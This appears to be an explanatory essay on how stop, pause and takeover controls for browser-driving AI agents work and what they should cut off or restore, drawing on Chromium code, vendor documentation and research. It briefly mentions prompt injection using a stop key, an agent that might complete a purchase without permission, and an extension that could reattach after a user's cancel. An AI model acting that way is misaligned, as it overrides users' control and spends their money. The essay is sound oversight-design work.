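# Stop controls for AI agents that drive a browser: what they should cut off and what they should restore

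## What a stop control has to act on when an agent drives a browser

A browser agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a web page and issues clicks, keystrokes and navigation to carry out a task that a user has described in ordinary words. People use such agents to compare products, fill in forms, book tables and sort mail. Working versions existed by 2023. *OpenAgents* (Xie, Zhou et al., 2023) presented a web agent that drove Chrome through an extension, and the paper listed the user's ability to watch the agent and intervene among the design's benefits. Google now ships an agent inside Chrome, Anthropic offers one as a Chrome extension, and OpenAI publishes tools for developers to build their own.

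In an ordinary chatbot, a stop button does little more than cut off a stream of text. A browser agent may have half filled a form, sent a payment or given a third party access to an account before its user presses stop, possibly all while signed in as the user. So it isn't obvious what "stop" should mean. At a minimum, a stop ends the *agent run*, the execution of one agent on one task from instruction to end. (A pause only suspends the run, so that it can resume.) Whether a stop should also act on what the run has already started or changed depends on where those things are, and the easiest way to find them is to follow a single click.

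### The path of one click

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on these agents, describes the general form of the loop the program runs: the agent gathers the content of the current page, sends it to the model with the original task, gets back an instruction such as a click on a button labelled "Continue", carries it out, and repeats the process on the resulting page. The content may be a screenshot, the tree of elements the browser builds from the page's code, or both. Unlike older automation tools such as Selenium, which replay a script that a programmer wrote beforehand, a browser agent has no script, so nobody can look up what it was about to do next.

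A model operates a browser only through the developer's code. In Google's guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, the model returns a short piece of structured text containing the name of an action ("click"), a position (x = 450, y = 120) on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, and a note of what the click is for. The code converts the position to pixels. In the 1440 by 900 pixel browser window of Google's sample, the point is 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top. The code passes that point to Playwright, a library for operating browsers, to make the click, then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model to ask for the next step.

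The agent's commands reach the browser through a connection called the control channel. For Chrome, this channel usually carries the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a command interface built for debugging that lets outside programs and extensions inspect and operate the browser. According to Google's *chrome.debugger* reference, an extension attaches to one or more tabs and then sends commands to each. Anthropic's extension works this way, and the company's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes the debugger permission as "what allows Claude to actually control your browser".

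The protocol's mouse command gives a position and an event type but doesn't identify a button on the page. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, defines pressing and releasing the mouse button as separate event types, so one click takes at least two commands.

Chrome splits the handling of a click between processes, as Google's *Input is coming to the Compositor* describes. When a person clicks, the browser process receives the event but has only its position, so it passes the event's type and coordinates to the renderer process, which handles the tab's content. The renderer finds what lies under that point and runs any code the page has attached there. A click sent over the control channel goes through the same final steps. Chrome bundles continuous movements, such as scrolling, until the next frame, but it forwards presses and releases at once, so a click waits very little inside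 the browser unless the page is busy.

Chrome looks for a click's target only when the click arrives, so a click aimed at one button will land on another if the page has shifted in the meantime. The sample code in OpenAI's current developer guide guards against this by checking the control's position again immediately before clicking. This also matters for stopping, because a leftover click that fires after the user has started to rearrange the page hits whatever is now in that spot.

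Suppose the agent clicks "Pay". The page's code creates a request to the shop's server but can't send it over the network directly. Addyo's *How modern browsers work* explains that the renderer passes its requests to the browser process, and a dedicated network service sends them. Once the request has left the computer, the server charges the card or declines it, then sends a reply that may take a few seconds or never arrive.

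### Six layers

Along this path there are six places where a stop could do something. The browser has full control of only some of them.

| Layer | What it consists of | What the browser can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model call | A request to the model that has not yet produced an answer | Nothing, unless the agent is part of the browser. The agent program can drop the request or ignore the answer. |
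| Pending input | Actions the model has chosen that are not yet complete in the page, whether queued, sent or half performed | Refuse whatever has not yet reached it. The queue itself usually sits in the agent program. |
| The control channel | The connection that carries the agent's commands | Close it. |
| The page in memory | Text in form fields, running scripts, anything unsaved | Keep it, reload it or close the tab. |
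| Sign-in sessions and grants | The state, usually a cookie, by which a website treats a browser as a signed-in user; standing permissions given to an application or account | Delete its own copy of a cookie. The service decides what remains valid. |
| Effects on remote servers | A payment, a sent message, a saved record | Nothing directly. It can only carry a new request, such as a cancellation. |

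The second layer can be large, because one answer from the model can hold many actions. In OpenAI's structured format, the answer holds an ordered list of actions and arrives with the status "completed", which means only that the model has finished writing the list. The application still has to execute it. For its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends another format, in which the model writes a script with loops and conditions that the application runs against the browser. One such script can produce dozens of clicks, and a stop that only cancels the next model call would let all of them through.

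Even a single action can come apart in the middle. The typing action in Google's sample code clicks the field, selects everything in it, deletes the selection, types the new text and, if the model asked for it, presses Enter. A halt after the deletion and before the typing leaves an empty field where the user's own words may have stood. The sample works through its list of actions without checking between them whether anyone has cancelled. (It is sample code, and a shipping product presumably does better.)

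The browser's power is least in doubt at the control channel. To *detach* is to end the channel to a tab while leaving the tab open. This blocks further commands but does not take back anything the page has already received.

The vocabulary for the fifth layer is confusing because the industry uses "session" for several different things. In Anthropic's documentation, a session is a conversation with Claude that belongs to the user's Claude account and can move between devices. In OpenAI's guide, it is mostly the browser or desktop that an application keeps open between model calls. For a stop control, the important distinction is between an agent run and a *sign-in session*, because either can end while the other continues. Stopping the run leaves Chrome signed in to the same sites, and signing out of a site leaves the agent running in front of a login page. Because of the same separation,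 OpenAI warns developers that continuing the model's conversation "does not restore a browser session, login state, or runtime variables".

When someone approves a consent page that lets an application read their mail, the mail service records a permission, or grant, for that application. The grant remains after the person closes Chrome and, as a rule, after they sign out. Withdrawing it requires revocation, which means making it invalid at the service that accepts it.

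At the last layer, Chrome can drop its connection to the payment server while it waits for the reply. But the server may already have charged the card, in which case dropping the connection only prevents the user from seeing the confirmation. The remaining option is a *compensating action*, a new action, such as cancelling the order, that counteracts one that can't be erased.

### What the agent inherits from the user

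How much can be lost in these layers depends on where the agent runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish three types: an extension in the user's own browser, a fresh browser on the user's machine, and a remote browser. An agent built into the browser, like Google's, is a fourth type.

In their account, an extension inherits the most. It works in the browser the user already has open, with direct access to the tabs, the sign-in sessions and, depending on its permissions, local files. Anthropic's extension puts the tabs it opens into a colored group so that the user can tell them apart. But the user can also drag other tabs into that group to let Claude work on them. The group then holds both agent-owned tabs (those the agent opened for its own work) and tabs with the user's own unfinished work.

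An agent built into the browser inherits much the same access. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that the agent can reach the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in. With the user's permission, Google's password manager will also sign the agent in to other sites without showing it the password. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that a hijacked agent in a local browser could do severe damage because of these sign-ins. But because one company writes both the agent and the browser, a single stop button could in principle act on the model call, the queue, the channel and the page together.

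A separate local browser starts with none of the user's cookies or saved passwords, but the agent may sign in to sites during the task, and the browser can still reach local files because it runs on the user's machine. A single setting can remove this separation. Google's Chrome DevTools MCP server, which connects coding agents to Chrome, runs Chrome with a separate profile by default and can use temporary profiles instead. But Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) announced an option to connect the server to the Chrome the user is already running. The user must approve each connection, and Chrome shows a banner while it lasts. With the option on, the agent can read all the data in the user's profile, including open tabs and cookies, according to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*. Google recommends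 the option for picking up a task partway through, such as a complex checkout.

A remote browser runs on a provider's machine and starts without the user's cookies, files or open tabs. Some providers let the user enter credentials and keep them between runs, as OpenAI's Operator did when Shapira and colleagues tested it. The stop command has to reach the provider, and switching off the user's own computer may not stop the agent.

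Products mix these arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* page, Claude can use either the user's signed-in Chrome or a browser built into Claude, which is the default for new users. 9to5Mac reports that the in-app browser in Anthropic's coding product uses an isolated profile. Google's Gemini Spark assistant can use either the user's Chrome or a remote browser. If the user stops it in Chrome's side panel, it may continue remotely, and the user has to press a different stop button to cancel the task.

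When an agent runs in a throwaway browser, closing the whole browser works tolerably well as a stop. It discards the pages and cookies on that machine and leaves only what has reached the servers. Closing the user's own browser would wipe out the user's work along with the agent's, which makes this the hard case and the one worth testing proposals on.

### Three tabs and a consent page

An agent is working in the user's own Chrome, signed in to everything the user normally uses. At the moment the user presses stop:

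- Tab A holds an expense claim. The user typed half of it and the agent typed the other half, and nobody has submitted it.
- Tab B holds an email draft that nobody has sent.
- In tab C the agent has clicked "Pay". The click has gone through, and no reply has come.
- A minute earlier, the agent approved a consent page that gives an outside application access to the user's mailbox.

Shipped products try to prevent some of this. Google's agent may hand the user the final step of a payment or the acceptance of terms of service, and Anthropic promises that its agent will wait for the user before making a purchase. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier edition of its guide, tells developers to ask for confirmation immediately before a financial transaction and before any change to account permissions or persistent access. These checks make the example rarer, but it can still happen, because a user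 can approve a payment and regret it two seconds later, and because the checks can fail. Google warns that its agent might complete a purchase without permission. So suppose the user clicked through both confirmations too fast, or neither appeared.

A stop control now has to act on all six layers. The model may be composing its next answer, and earlier actions may still be waiting in the queue, perhaps more typing for tab A. The control channel is open to three tabs, two of which hold unfinished text, and the text in tab A has two authors. The mail service has recorded a new grant. The payment may be on its way to the server, or it may have gone through or failed, and there is no way to tell which from the browser.

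Ending the run and closing the channel would deal with the model, the queue and the channel, but the outside application could keep reading the mailbox. Reloading tab A would fetch the page again and discard whatever it held only in memory. This would clear anything the agent had typed wrongly, but would probably also erase the user's half of the claim.

The order in which the stop acts also matters. If the stop reloads tab A while the channel is still open, the agent gets a blank form to type into. If the stop first signs the user out everywhere, the user may lose the quickest way to find out whether the payment went through.

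No vendor or researcher appears to have named and defended a complete answer. OpenAI tells developers to "support cancellation" but leaves them to decide what that involves: "Your application owns the session, permissions, and cleanup." Competing views can still be found in what products do when someone presses the stop button, in their documentation, and in papers on related problems. They differ on which of the six layers a stop should act on, and in what order.

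## Closing the control channel and discarding pending input

A stop has to keep the agent from doing anything more, whatever should happen to pages, accounts and payments. To do this, it must close the control channel, or refuse what comes through it, and discard the pending input. If that fails, the rest of the stop is unsafe, because the agent may still be typing into a form that the user is trying to repair.

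Vendors have built this part differently. Anthropic's extension depends on Chrome's debugger interface, Google's agent has its own code inside Chrome, and Claude's desktop computer use relies on the Esc key.

### The Cancel button on Chrome's warning bar

While an extension is attached to a tab through the debugger interface, Chrome shows a bar with the extension's name and the words "is debugging the browser". In an older version of the bar's code (Chromium, 2018), the only button is Cancel, and closing the bar has the same effect as pressing Cancel. The bar stays in place when the user goes to another page. If the extension's name is too long to fit, Chrome truncates it and keeps the warning.

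Each extension gets one bar, however many tabs it is attached to. The code keeps a list of the extension's open connections and goes through all of them when the user dismisses the bar. If Chrome still works this way, one click on Cancel in the running example would detach the agent from tabs A, B and C.

The extension can detect that it has been detached from a tab through the onDetach event. According to Google, the event gives the reason as either "target_closed", when the tab has gone, or "canceled_by_user". Opening Chrome's developer tools on the tab also ends the connection, and an extension with its own stop button can call a detach command for each tab. The extension can use the reason to distinguish a user who wants to remove the agent from one who just closed a tab, but an extension that ignores the reason can attach again. OpenClaw (2026), an open-source agent, gained a check in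 February 2026 that prevents this.

HttpWatch is an extension that records network traffic. Its help page, *Recording is Stopped by Clicking on Debugging Banner*, warns that recording stops immediately if the user presses Cancel on Chrome's debugging banner or closes it. The page also gives a command-line option that hides the banner, but starting Chrome with that option removes the Cancel button too.

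A visible bar also doesn't prove that the agent is still connected. With the Chromium change *Don't close infobar on first chrome.debugger.detach*, the bar closes some time after the extension detaches (a comment in the older code put the delay at five seconds).

Cancel acts on only one of the six layers, the control channel. Until the extension's own code handles the event, the extension may keep requesting next steps from the model and may hold a queue of actions that can no longer reach the tabs.

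### Stop and Pause in Chrome's own agent

Chrome's built-in agent doesn't depend on the debugger bar, and its code can act on more of the layers. According to comments in Chromium (2025), an agent run is a task with a set of tabs, and only whoever controls the task, the agent or the user, can interact with those tabs.

The part of the program that communicates with the model sends a list of actions to an execution engine inside the browser. For each action, the engine in Chromium (2025) runs safety checks, prepares and verifies the tool that will perform the action, updates the interface, performs the action, and updates the interface again. A running action can also add follow-up actions to the queue, and a stop can arrive at any of these points.

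When the user presses stop, the code in Chromium (2025), as it stood in July 2026, does the following:

1. If the model's side is still waiting for the result of its last list of actions, the code answers immediately with the result "task went away".
2. It cancels the actions under way.
3. It records the time and the reason for the stop, and removes every tab from the task.
4. It moves the task to the state "Cancelled" and notifies the interface.

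A stopped run can't leave the "Cancelled" state, so it can't resume. Any list of actions that arrives later gets the same "task went away" response and isn't carried out. This is an advantage over a stop implemented only in the agent program, because the browser itself rejects late answers from the model.

The task also ends as "Cancelled" when the user starts a new chat, loads an old one, or closes one of the task's tabs. In the example, closing tab B would therefore also end the run in tabs A and C. In a note in the code, a developer asks whether a paused task should be exempt from this.

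While the agent was using the tab, Chrome gave the page focus and kept it awake even in the background. Removing the tab from the task ends only that treatment. The code does not reload, navigate or close the tab, so the expense claim in tab A would still be there, including both the user's half and the agent's half.

Cancelling an action prevents its remaining steps from starting, but it doesn't take back a mouse press that the page has already received. The steps run one after another, and each unfinished step holds a reference to the engine so that it can report when it is done. The engine invalidates those references, so a step that finishes late can't report back and the next step never begins. Because the code sends "task went away" before it cancels anything, the run's record can't show whether the last click landed. If the user had pressed stop during the click on "Pay", the record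 would be the same whether or not the page received that click.

Unlike Stop, Pause has a flag that controls whether the action in progress is cancelled. By default it is, and the code then proceeds much as it does for Stop but keeps the task and its tabs. If the flag is off, the engine only suspends its work, and the action may still complete. According to the comment beside the flag, completion then resumes the task, but the code does this only if the agent asked for the pause. If the user paused the task, it stays paused until someone resumes it.

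### The Esc key in Claude's computer use

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a research preview in which Claude operates applications on a Mac. Claude can look at browsers in this mode but can't click or type in them, so it isn't strictly a browser agent. Its stop control is still relevant because it addresses a problem with a stop button in a side panel, which the user must find and reach while something else is moving the pointer.

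Pressing Esc immediately aborts Claude's current action, restores the windows Claude had hidden, and returns control to the user. Ctrl+C in the terminal does the same. Esc works from any application, and the user sees a notification of this the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn.

A key press normally goes to the application in front, and in most dialogs Esc means "close this". Claude's program consumes the key press, so the application never receives it. Anthropic says this keeps prompt injection (text planted on the screen to mislead the agent) from using the stop key to dismiss a dialog. Even without an attacker, if a browser agent used Esc as its stop key and the key press also reached the page, stopping the agent might close the draft in tab B.

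The program also locks the machine so that only one running copy of Claude Code, or session, can control the screen at a time. A session now keeps this lock until it exits, even if the user presses Esc. According to the June 2026 version of the same Anthropic page, stopping a session released the lock, so a second session could start clicking as soon as the user stopped the first. The second session now gets an error instead, which seems better for someone who pressed Esc to get the machine back. But the stopped session still holds the lock, and the user's approvals of particular applications also last until the session ends, so the next instruction can start Claude clicking in those applications again without a new request for approval.

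### How far the input has got

What a stop can do about pending input depends on how far the input has travelled:

- *Chosen but not sent.* The model has decided on the action, but the agent program hasn't passed it to the browser. The program can simply drop it.
- *Sent but not executed.* The command is on its way to the page or waiting behind the page's other work. The agent program can no longer drop it.
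- *Half performed.* The page has received part of the action. Some of the text is in the field, or a mouse button or a key such as Shift is down and hasn't come up.

Input can wait in the first of these positions for several seconds. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.51 seconds between when an agent observes the screen and when it acts on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The paper's system, NightWatch, adds a small model that monitors the screen during that gap and can discard an action before it is sent.

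In one case, an agent playing a colour-matching game had to click the cyan swatch. It chose the correct one, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds its model took to output the click. Just before the click was sent, NightWatch used its small model to check whether the target was still in the same place. The small model gave a probability of 0.97 that it was not, above the threshold of 0.8, so NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange swatch. The agent looked again and solved the task with its next click.

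Su and colleagues tested this check by switching it off on 49 web tasks in which the page changes by itself. The share of actions sent after their target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%, and task success fell from 44.2% to 36.1%. On OSWorld, where the screen is mostly static, NightWatch discarded an action only about once in 33 tasks.

No one pressed stop in these experiments, but a user who stops an agent and begins to tidy up creates the same situation, in which a click chosen for the old page can land on the changed one. Nearly six seconds is plenty of time to press stop, close a dialog and scroll down to see what happened. A stop control can also be simpler than NightWatch, because it can discard all unsent input without needing a model to judge whether a click still makes sense.

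A command sent by the agent program normally waits only briefly before it runs, unless the page is busy. Google's reference doesn't specify what happens to a command that Chrome has accepted but not yet run when the connection closes, so it's safest to assume that the command will run. According to the reference, an extension gets a reply to each command, so it can track which ones are outstanding. A careful stop control would send no new commands, wait briefly for the outstanding replies, and then detach. If it detaches before they arrive, it should tell the user that the last click may still take effect.

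Half-performed actions are awkward to handle. An interrupted typing action can leave a field blank, as in Google's sample code. A modifier key that stays down is a subtler problem because it can change the effect of the user's own input. With Ctrl down, for example, an ordinary click on a link opens it in a new tab.

### A counter that goes up at every stop

Dropping the queue doesn't deal with an answer that the model is still writing. Checking a flag before every action to see whether the user has stopped the agent blocks actions from that answer, but only until the user starts the agent again.

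A counter that goes up each time the user presses stop prevents an old action from running after a restart. Suppose the counter is at 7 when the agent takes a screenshot and asks the model what to do. The program stamps that request with 7. The user presses stop, which raises the counter to 8, and then starts a new run with a better instruction, whose requests are stamped 8. The model's answer to the old request then arrives, stamped 7, with an instruction to click "Pay". A gate in front of the browser compares the stamp with the counter and discards the click. With a simple flag, the click would have gone through, because the new run would have set the flag back to "running".

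A note in Chromium's code describes a related fault. When someone pauses the task, the model's side gets its reply immediately, while the engine is still cancelling the old actions. If cancelling takes longer than expected and the user has already resumed the task, the late report from the cancelled actions can be mistaken for the result of the new ones. This doesn't let old clicks through, but it gives the model a false account of what happened on the page. The note suggests using a cancellable callback or adding special handling for results from a pause. Giving each list of actions its own number would also catch the mix-up.

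Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built such a counter into TaskVM, a research prototype that lets users edit an agent's task while it runs. They call the counter an epoch. A pause freezes the run at the next boundary between steps, and if the user then changes the task, the epoch goes up by one. A gate discards any proposal that belongs to an earlier epoch. The authors are careful to add that this does nothing about actions the system has already sent. (TaskVM can also try to roll those back, which belongs with the view that a stop should put the pages back.)

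In its developers' benchmark, TaskVM passed the check that pause and stop commands halt execution in all 36 task instances. It met every requirement in only 21 of them, so the other 15 failed on requirements other than halting. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since the same team designed both the system and the check, and a test with 36 instances could easily miss a rare timing fault.

The gate's position matters as much as the counter, because the gate can't stop anything that has already passed it. If the model writes a script that issues dozens of clicks, a gate that checks each answer from the model would check the script once and let it run to the end. The gate has to check each command to the browser, as late as possible. Chrome's own agent can do this inside the browser. An extension has to do it in its own code, because the debugger interface has no field for a stop number.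 It also has to close the channel afterwards as a second barrier.

### Releasing a held button can finish the click

Test engineers had to deal with held keys long before browser agents existed. The standard they use to operate browsers, drafted in W3C's *WebDriver* (2017), has a Release Actions command. In a newer version of the protocol, the command releases all held keys and pointer buttons and resets the input state, according to MDN's *input.releaseActions command*.

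Chen (2019), in *[ChromeDriver] Implement Release Actions for keys*, added what the standard calls an "input cancel list" to ChromeDriver, the program that operates Chrome for automated tests. Each time a key is pressed, ChromeDriver records the matching key release in the list. The Release Actions command then runs the list in reverse, so the last key pressed is released first.

A test in Selenium's *Actions API* shows the benefit of releasing held keys and buttons. The script holds down the mouse button and Shift and presses "a", which produces a capital "A". It then releases everything and presses "a" again, which produces a lower-case "a". Without the release, whoever typed next would have typed in capitals.

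If a stop control uses the command while a mouse button is held down, though, it can trigger an unwanted click, because a click consists of a press and a release, and the page receives the release as ordinary input. A test in the documentation of thirtyfour, a Rust library for controlling browsers, shows this. The script presses and holds the mouse on a button, and the page reports "Button 1 down". The script then resets all actions, and the page reports "Button 1 clicked".

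Releasing a held mouse button can complete a click. If the user stops the agent after it has pressed the button on "Pay" but before it has released it, a stop control that releases the button as cleanup would make the payment. Releasing the button partway through a drag should similarly drop the file or calendar entry wherever the pointer is. The test in thirtyfour covers only the click, so the point about dragging is an inference from how dragging works.

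If an agent is stopped halfway through a click, the stop control can move the pointer to an empty part of the page before releasing the mouse button, as people do when they change their mind. For a drag, it can first send the page an Esc keypress, which usually cancels the drag. Releasing a held key is less dangerous, though some pages react when a key comes up.

All of this has to happen before the channel closes, because a detached agent can't release anything. When the user presses Cancel on Chrome's warning bar, the channel closes first, and Google's reference includes no guarantee that Chrome will release the keys and buttons the agent was holding down. An agent can reduce the risk of leaving one held down by sending each release as soon as it can after the press.

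### Aborting at once or finishing the current step

Existing systems differ in how they handle the action in progress. Claude's computer use and Chrome's Stop abort it, while TaskVM lets the current step finish before stopping. Chrome's Pause can do either, depending on its flag.

Aborting has the more obvious appeal because people usually press stop in response to something they can see happening, and the current step may be what they want to prevent. A step can also be long, such as a script with dozens of clicks or several paragraphs of typing with Enter at the end. A user who watches the agent type for another ten seconds after pressing stop will reasonably conclude that the button is broken. Aborting also means the user doesn't have to trust the developer's definition of a step.

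The case for finishing rests on what an interrupted action leaves behind. A blank field or a held mouse button can be worse than either the old state or the new one. Finishing also preserves information. A completed step reports whether it worked, whereas an aborted one in Chrome reports "task went away" whatever happened. Someone who has to decide whether to press "Pay" again would much rather have the report. (Even a completed click shows only that the page received it, and the shop's reply is a separate matter.)

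This argument is stronger for a pause than for a stop. A paused agent will continue, so it needs to know what state the page is in. After a stop, no agent will continue from that state, and the user can look at the page. Chrome's code fits this reading, since cancelling is optional for Pause but Stop always cancels.

The blank field is also a weaker example than it first appears, because finishing the step would fill it with the agent's text, not the user's original words. Those words could be restored only from a saved copy.

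On balance, a stop should abort the current action, but it should clean up before closing the connection. It should send no more text, never press a final Enter or click a submit button, and release held keys and mouse buttons without completing a click. It should also record the interrupted action as "outcome unknown" rather than "failed", because a user who reads "failed" beside a payment is likely to pay twice. The cleanup needs a strict time limit, and half a second seems ample for a few key releases. If the page doesn't respond within that time, the stop should close the channel even if the cleanup is unfinished.

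### What detaching leaves behind

Google's reference describes detaching as ending a connection and doesn't mention any cleanup of the page, so whatever the agent has put on the page will probably stay until something else removes it.

An extension can use the debugger interface to run code in a page, change the page's structure and appearance, intercept network traffic and reach stored data. Code that the agent has run in the page can continue after the control channel closes. For example, a timer set to click a button every ten seconds keeps firing, and code attached to the "Submit" button still runs when the user presses it. Reloading the page clears this code but not changes to stored data.

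The page's own timers can also act on the agent's input after the user presses stop, even if the agent never ran any code. Many email services save a draft every few seconds. If tab B belongs to one of them, its page may save whatever the agent had typed by then, and the unfinished text will be on the server and on the user's phone. In tab A, a form might react to the agent's last keystroke by recalculating a total or checking a cost code. Closing the control channel doesn't prevent any of this, because the page is responding as it would to a human typist.

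Closing the channel also cannot recall requests that have already left the computer, such as the payment in tab C. If the user detaches the agent and leaves tab C open, the page can still show the shop's reply when it arrives.

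## The view that a stop should leave the pages alone and hand them to the user

The simplest policy is to do nothing to the pages the agent was working on. The stop ends the run and closes the control channel, and the user finds every tab as the agent left it. No vendor explicitly argues for this, but Google's and OpenAI's controls mostly seem to work this way.

### Why leave the pages alone

The user can usually tell by looking whether the agent's half of the expense claim is rubbish or exactly what they wanted. A stop control can't determine this, even though it can detect that a field in tab A contains text and may have a log of which characters the agent typed.

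Leaving a page alone also keeps the other options open. Someone who wants a clean page can reload it ten seconds later, but someone whose stop button has already reloaded the page may have no way to recover the unsaved text. So when it's unclear what to do, it makes sense to leave the page first and reload it afterwards if necessary. (This assumes that nothing bad happens in those ten seconds.)

People will also press stop sooner if they know they won't lose their work. If stopping the agent might erase twenty minutes of their typing, they will hesitate, and the agent will keep working in the meantime.

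How much this matters depends partly on whether most stops are corrections or emergencies. Nobody seems to have counted each kind for browser agents, but two sources come close.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, its coding agent, by reason. In 32% of them, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. In another 7%, users had enough help to go on alone, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. None of these reasons sounds like an emergency, though "excessive" could cover an agent doing far more than its user had asked. Together they account for 68% of interruptions, and the published table doesn't break down the rest. Coding is also a forgiving setting, because programmers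 can usually undo an agent's changes to their files.

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Huq, Wang and colleagues recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with a browser agent that they could pause and override. The ten tasks that everyone did took an average of 8.7 steps, of which people performed 1.6 themselves. They stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, ignored a preference (often one they hadn't thought to mention), or couldn't handle a dropdown or captcha. Some also stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo. The paper doesn't give the share of each reason. Of the tasks that people chose for themselves, 58% involved looking something up, which is unlikely to cause an emergency.

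So users probably stop an agent more often to correct it than to deal with an emergency, but the evidence is weak. Even if they do, one emergency can do more harm than a hundred lost paragraphs, so frequency alone isn't enough to decide the design.

### Interruption and takeover

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface patterns that regulators could require. One is control transfer, which they divide into interruption and takeover. In an interruption, the user pauses or stops the agent. In a takeover, the user also takes direct control of the environment the agent was working in, or of particular steps in its plan.

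Systems differ in where the user takes control. In OpenAI's Operator, the user hovered over a picture of the remote browser, and in ChatGPT agent, the user chooses a menu option. In Orca, a research browser, the user hovers over the agent's cursor. Cocoa, a research tool for scientific work, has a switch beside each step of the plan to assign that step to the agent or the user.

The difference between leaving a page alone and handing it to the user matters most when the browser is remote. If a provider stops the agent but doesn't let the user operate its browser, the page may stay open but be useless to the user. In the user's own Chrome, stopping the agent is enough to hand over the tabs.

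According to Feng and colleagues, the value of these controls also depends on what the system does with actions in progress or just completed. It could abort at once, finish the current step, or provide a safe way to roll back and follow up after a takeover. They leave the choice open. They read papers, watched demonstrations, and tried the systems where possible, which is a good way to learn what controls exist but a poor way to learn what happens to an action interrupted partway through.

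The case for aborting is even stronger for a takeover than for an ordinary pause, because the user is about to type into the same page and leftover keystrokes from the agent could end up in the middle of the user's sentence. The same cleanup of held keys and buttons should come first.

### What Google's and OpenAI's controls preserve

In Gemini in Chrome, the "Take over task" button is on the tab the agent is using. The user does whatever they like there and then presses "Resume" or "Give back task" in the chat, where the "Stop" button is too. Google recommends either "Stop" or "Take over task" to users who don't like what the agent is doing, but after a takeover the agent can resume with a single click.

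The agent can also start the handover itself. Besides payments, Google's *The new era of browsing* gives posting on social media as a step that it may ask the user to complete. (The same post lists filing expense reports among the things testers did with the agent, so tab A isn't far-fetched.)

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* described a takeover mode in which the agent asked the user to enter login credentials and payment details. OpenAI has since closed the Operator site and moved its functions into ChatGPT agent. According to the current help page, *ChatGPT agent*, the agent takes no screenshots while the user controls the browser. When the user returns control, the agent tries to continue "from the prior workflow state", but it may have to re-establish the run or ask the user to take over again.

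OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a launch post the company now marks as outdated, also described gentler interruptions. The user could send new instructions mid-task without losing the agent's progress, ask for a summary, or stop the task and receive partial results.

| Control | What it preserves | What the documentation doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini: "Take over task" | The task and its tab, which the user can now operate | The action in progress; how long a task can wait |
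| Gemini: "Give back task" or "Resume" | The task, which the agent continues | Whether the agent looks at the page again first, and whether it learns what the user changed |
| Gemini: "Stop" | Not stated | The action in progress, the page's contents, and any sign-ins made during the task |
| Gemini: closing the task's tab | Nothing unsaved in that tab | The task's other tabs |
| ChatGPT agent: "Take over browser" | The remote page, and the privacy of what the user types | The action in progress |
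| ChatGPT agent: stopping the task | Partial results, according to the launch post; cookies, until they expire or the user clears them | Whether the user can still operate the remote page |

Chromium's code fills one of these gaps by showing that Stop leaves the tab open without reloading it, but few users will read the code. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does during a task, including unexpected purchases, so they could reasonably expect to know what state the page will be in after they press Stop.

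### Handing the page back

After a takeover, the agent may return to a page that has changed in the meantime.

Suppose the agent in tab A has seen the hotel bill in the third row of the claim and is about to tick the "Reimbursable" box beside it. The user takes over, adds a taxi fare at the top, which moves the hotel bill to the fourth row, and gives the task back. If the agent relies on its earlier view of the page, it will tick the box in the third row, which now belongs to the expense that was in the second.

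Nexilume Research's *Nexus* (2026) includes a small experiment on this kind of mistake. The paper presents a platform for running agents across cloud servers and people's own devices. The platform numbers each stored observation of a page, and an action can carry the number of the observation it relies on. If a newer observation exists, the platform rejects the action.

The test page began with option A selected. The agent observed the page and planned to apply A. A separate program then changed the selection to B, as a user might during a takeover. The researchers made two attempts under each of four conditions:

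- *The agent looked again and revised its plan.* It did the right thing both times.
- *The platform stored a second observation, but the agent's action cited the first.* The platform rejected the action both times.
- *The action carried no observation number.* It went through both times and applied B, although the agent had intended A.
- *The page changed, but the platform stored no second observation.* The action passed the check both times and applied B.

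When the researchers repeated the experiment, the last three conditions gave the same results, but recovery was less reliable. After a rejection, the agent completed an authorized action in one of two attempts in the first experiment and in both attempts in the second. The cause of the one failure is unknown.

Two attempts are far too few to estimate a rate, but they test a mechanism, and the results follow from how the check works. The last condition resembles a takeover without screenshots, in which the user has changed the page but the agent's old observation is still the latest one on record. A check for stale observations will therefore miss the user's edits unless the product takes a new observation when the user hands back control. The product should also raise the stop counter at each takeover, so that no action chosen beforehand can run afterwards.

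Even after a fresh look at the page, the agent may not adapt to what the user now wants. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this on 165 tasks involving a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. A language model rewrote each task so that the opening instruction lacked a detail, contained an error or imposed an unnecessary condition, and a later message corrected it. The researchers first ran the agent on the opening instruction alone to see how many actions it took. They then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from the page it had reached.

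When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 38%, DeepSeek-V3.1 30%, Qwen3 26% and Mistral Large 3 23%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions. With the message, each model also failed one to five tasks that it had completed without it.

The comparison runs never received the message, and Opus succeeded in only 22 of its 165 on the missing-detail tasks. The comparison therefore shows that agents use corrections, but it doesn't show how much worse they do when they get the information late. Some of the failures would surely have happened even with a complete instruction from the start. The six models date from 2025, so newer ones probably do better.

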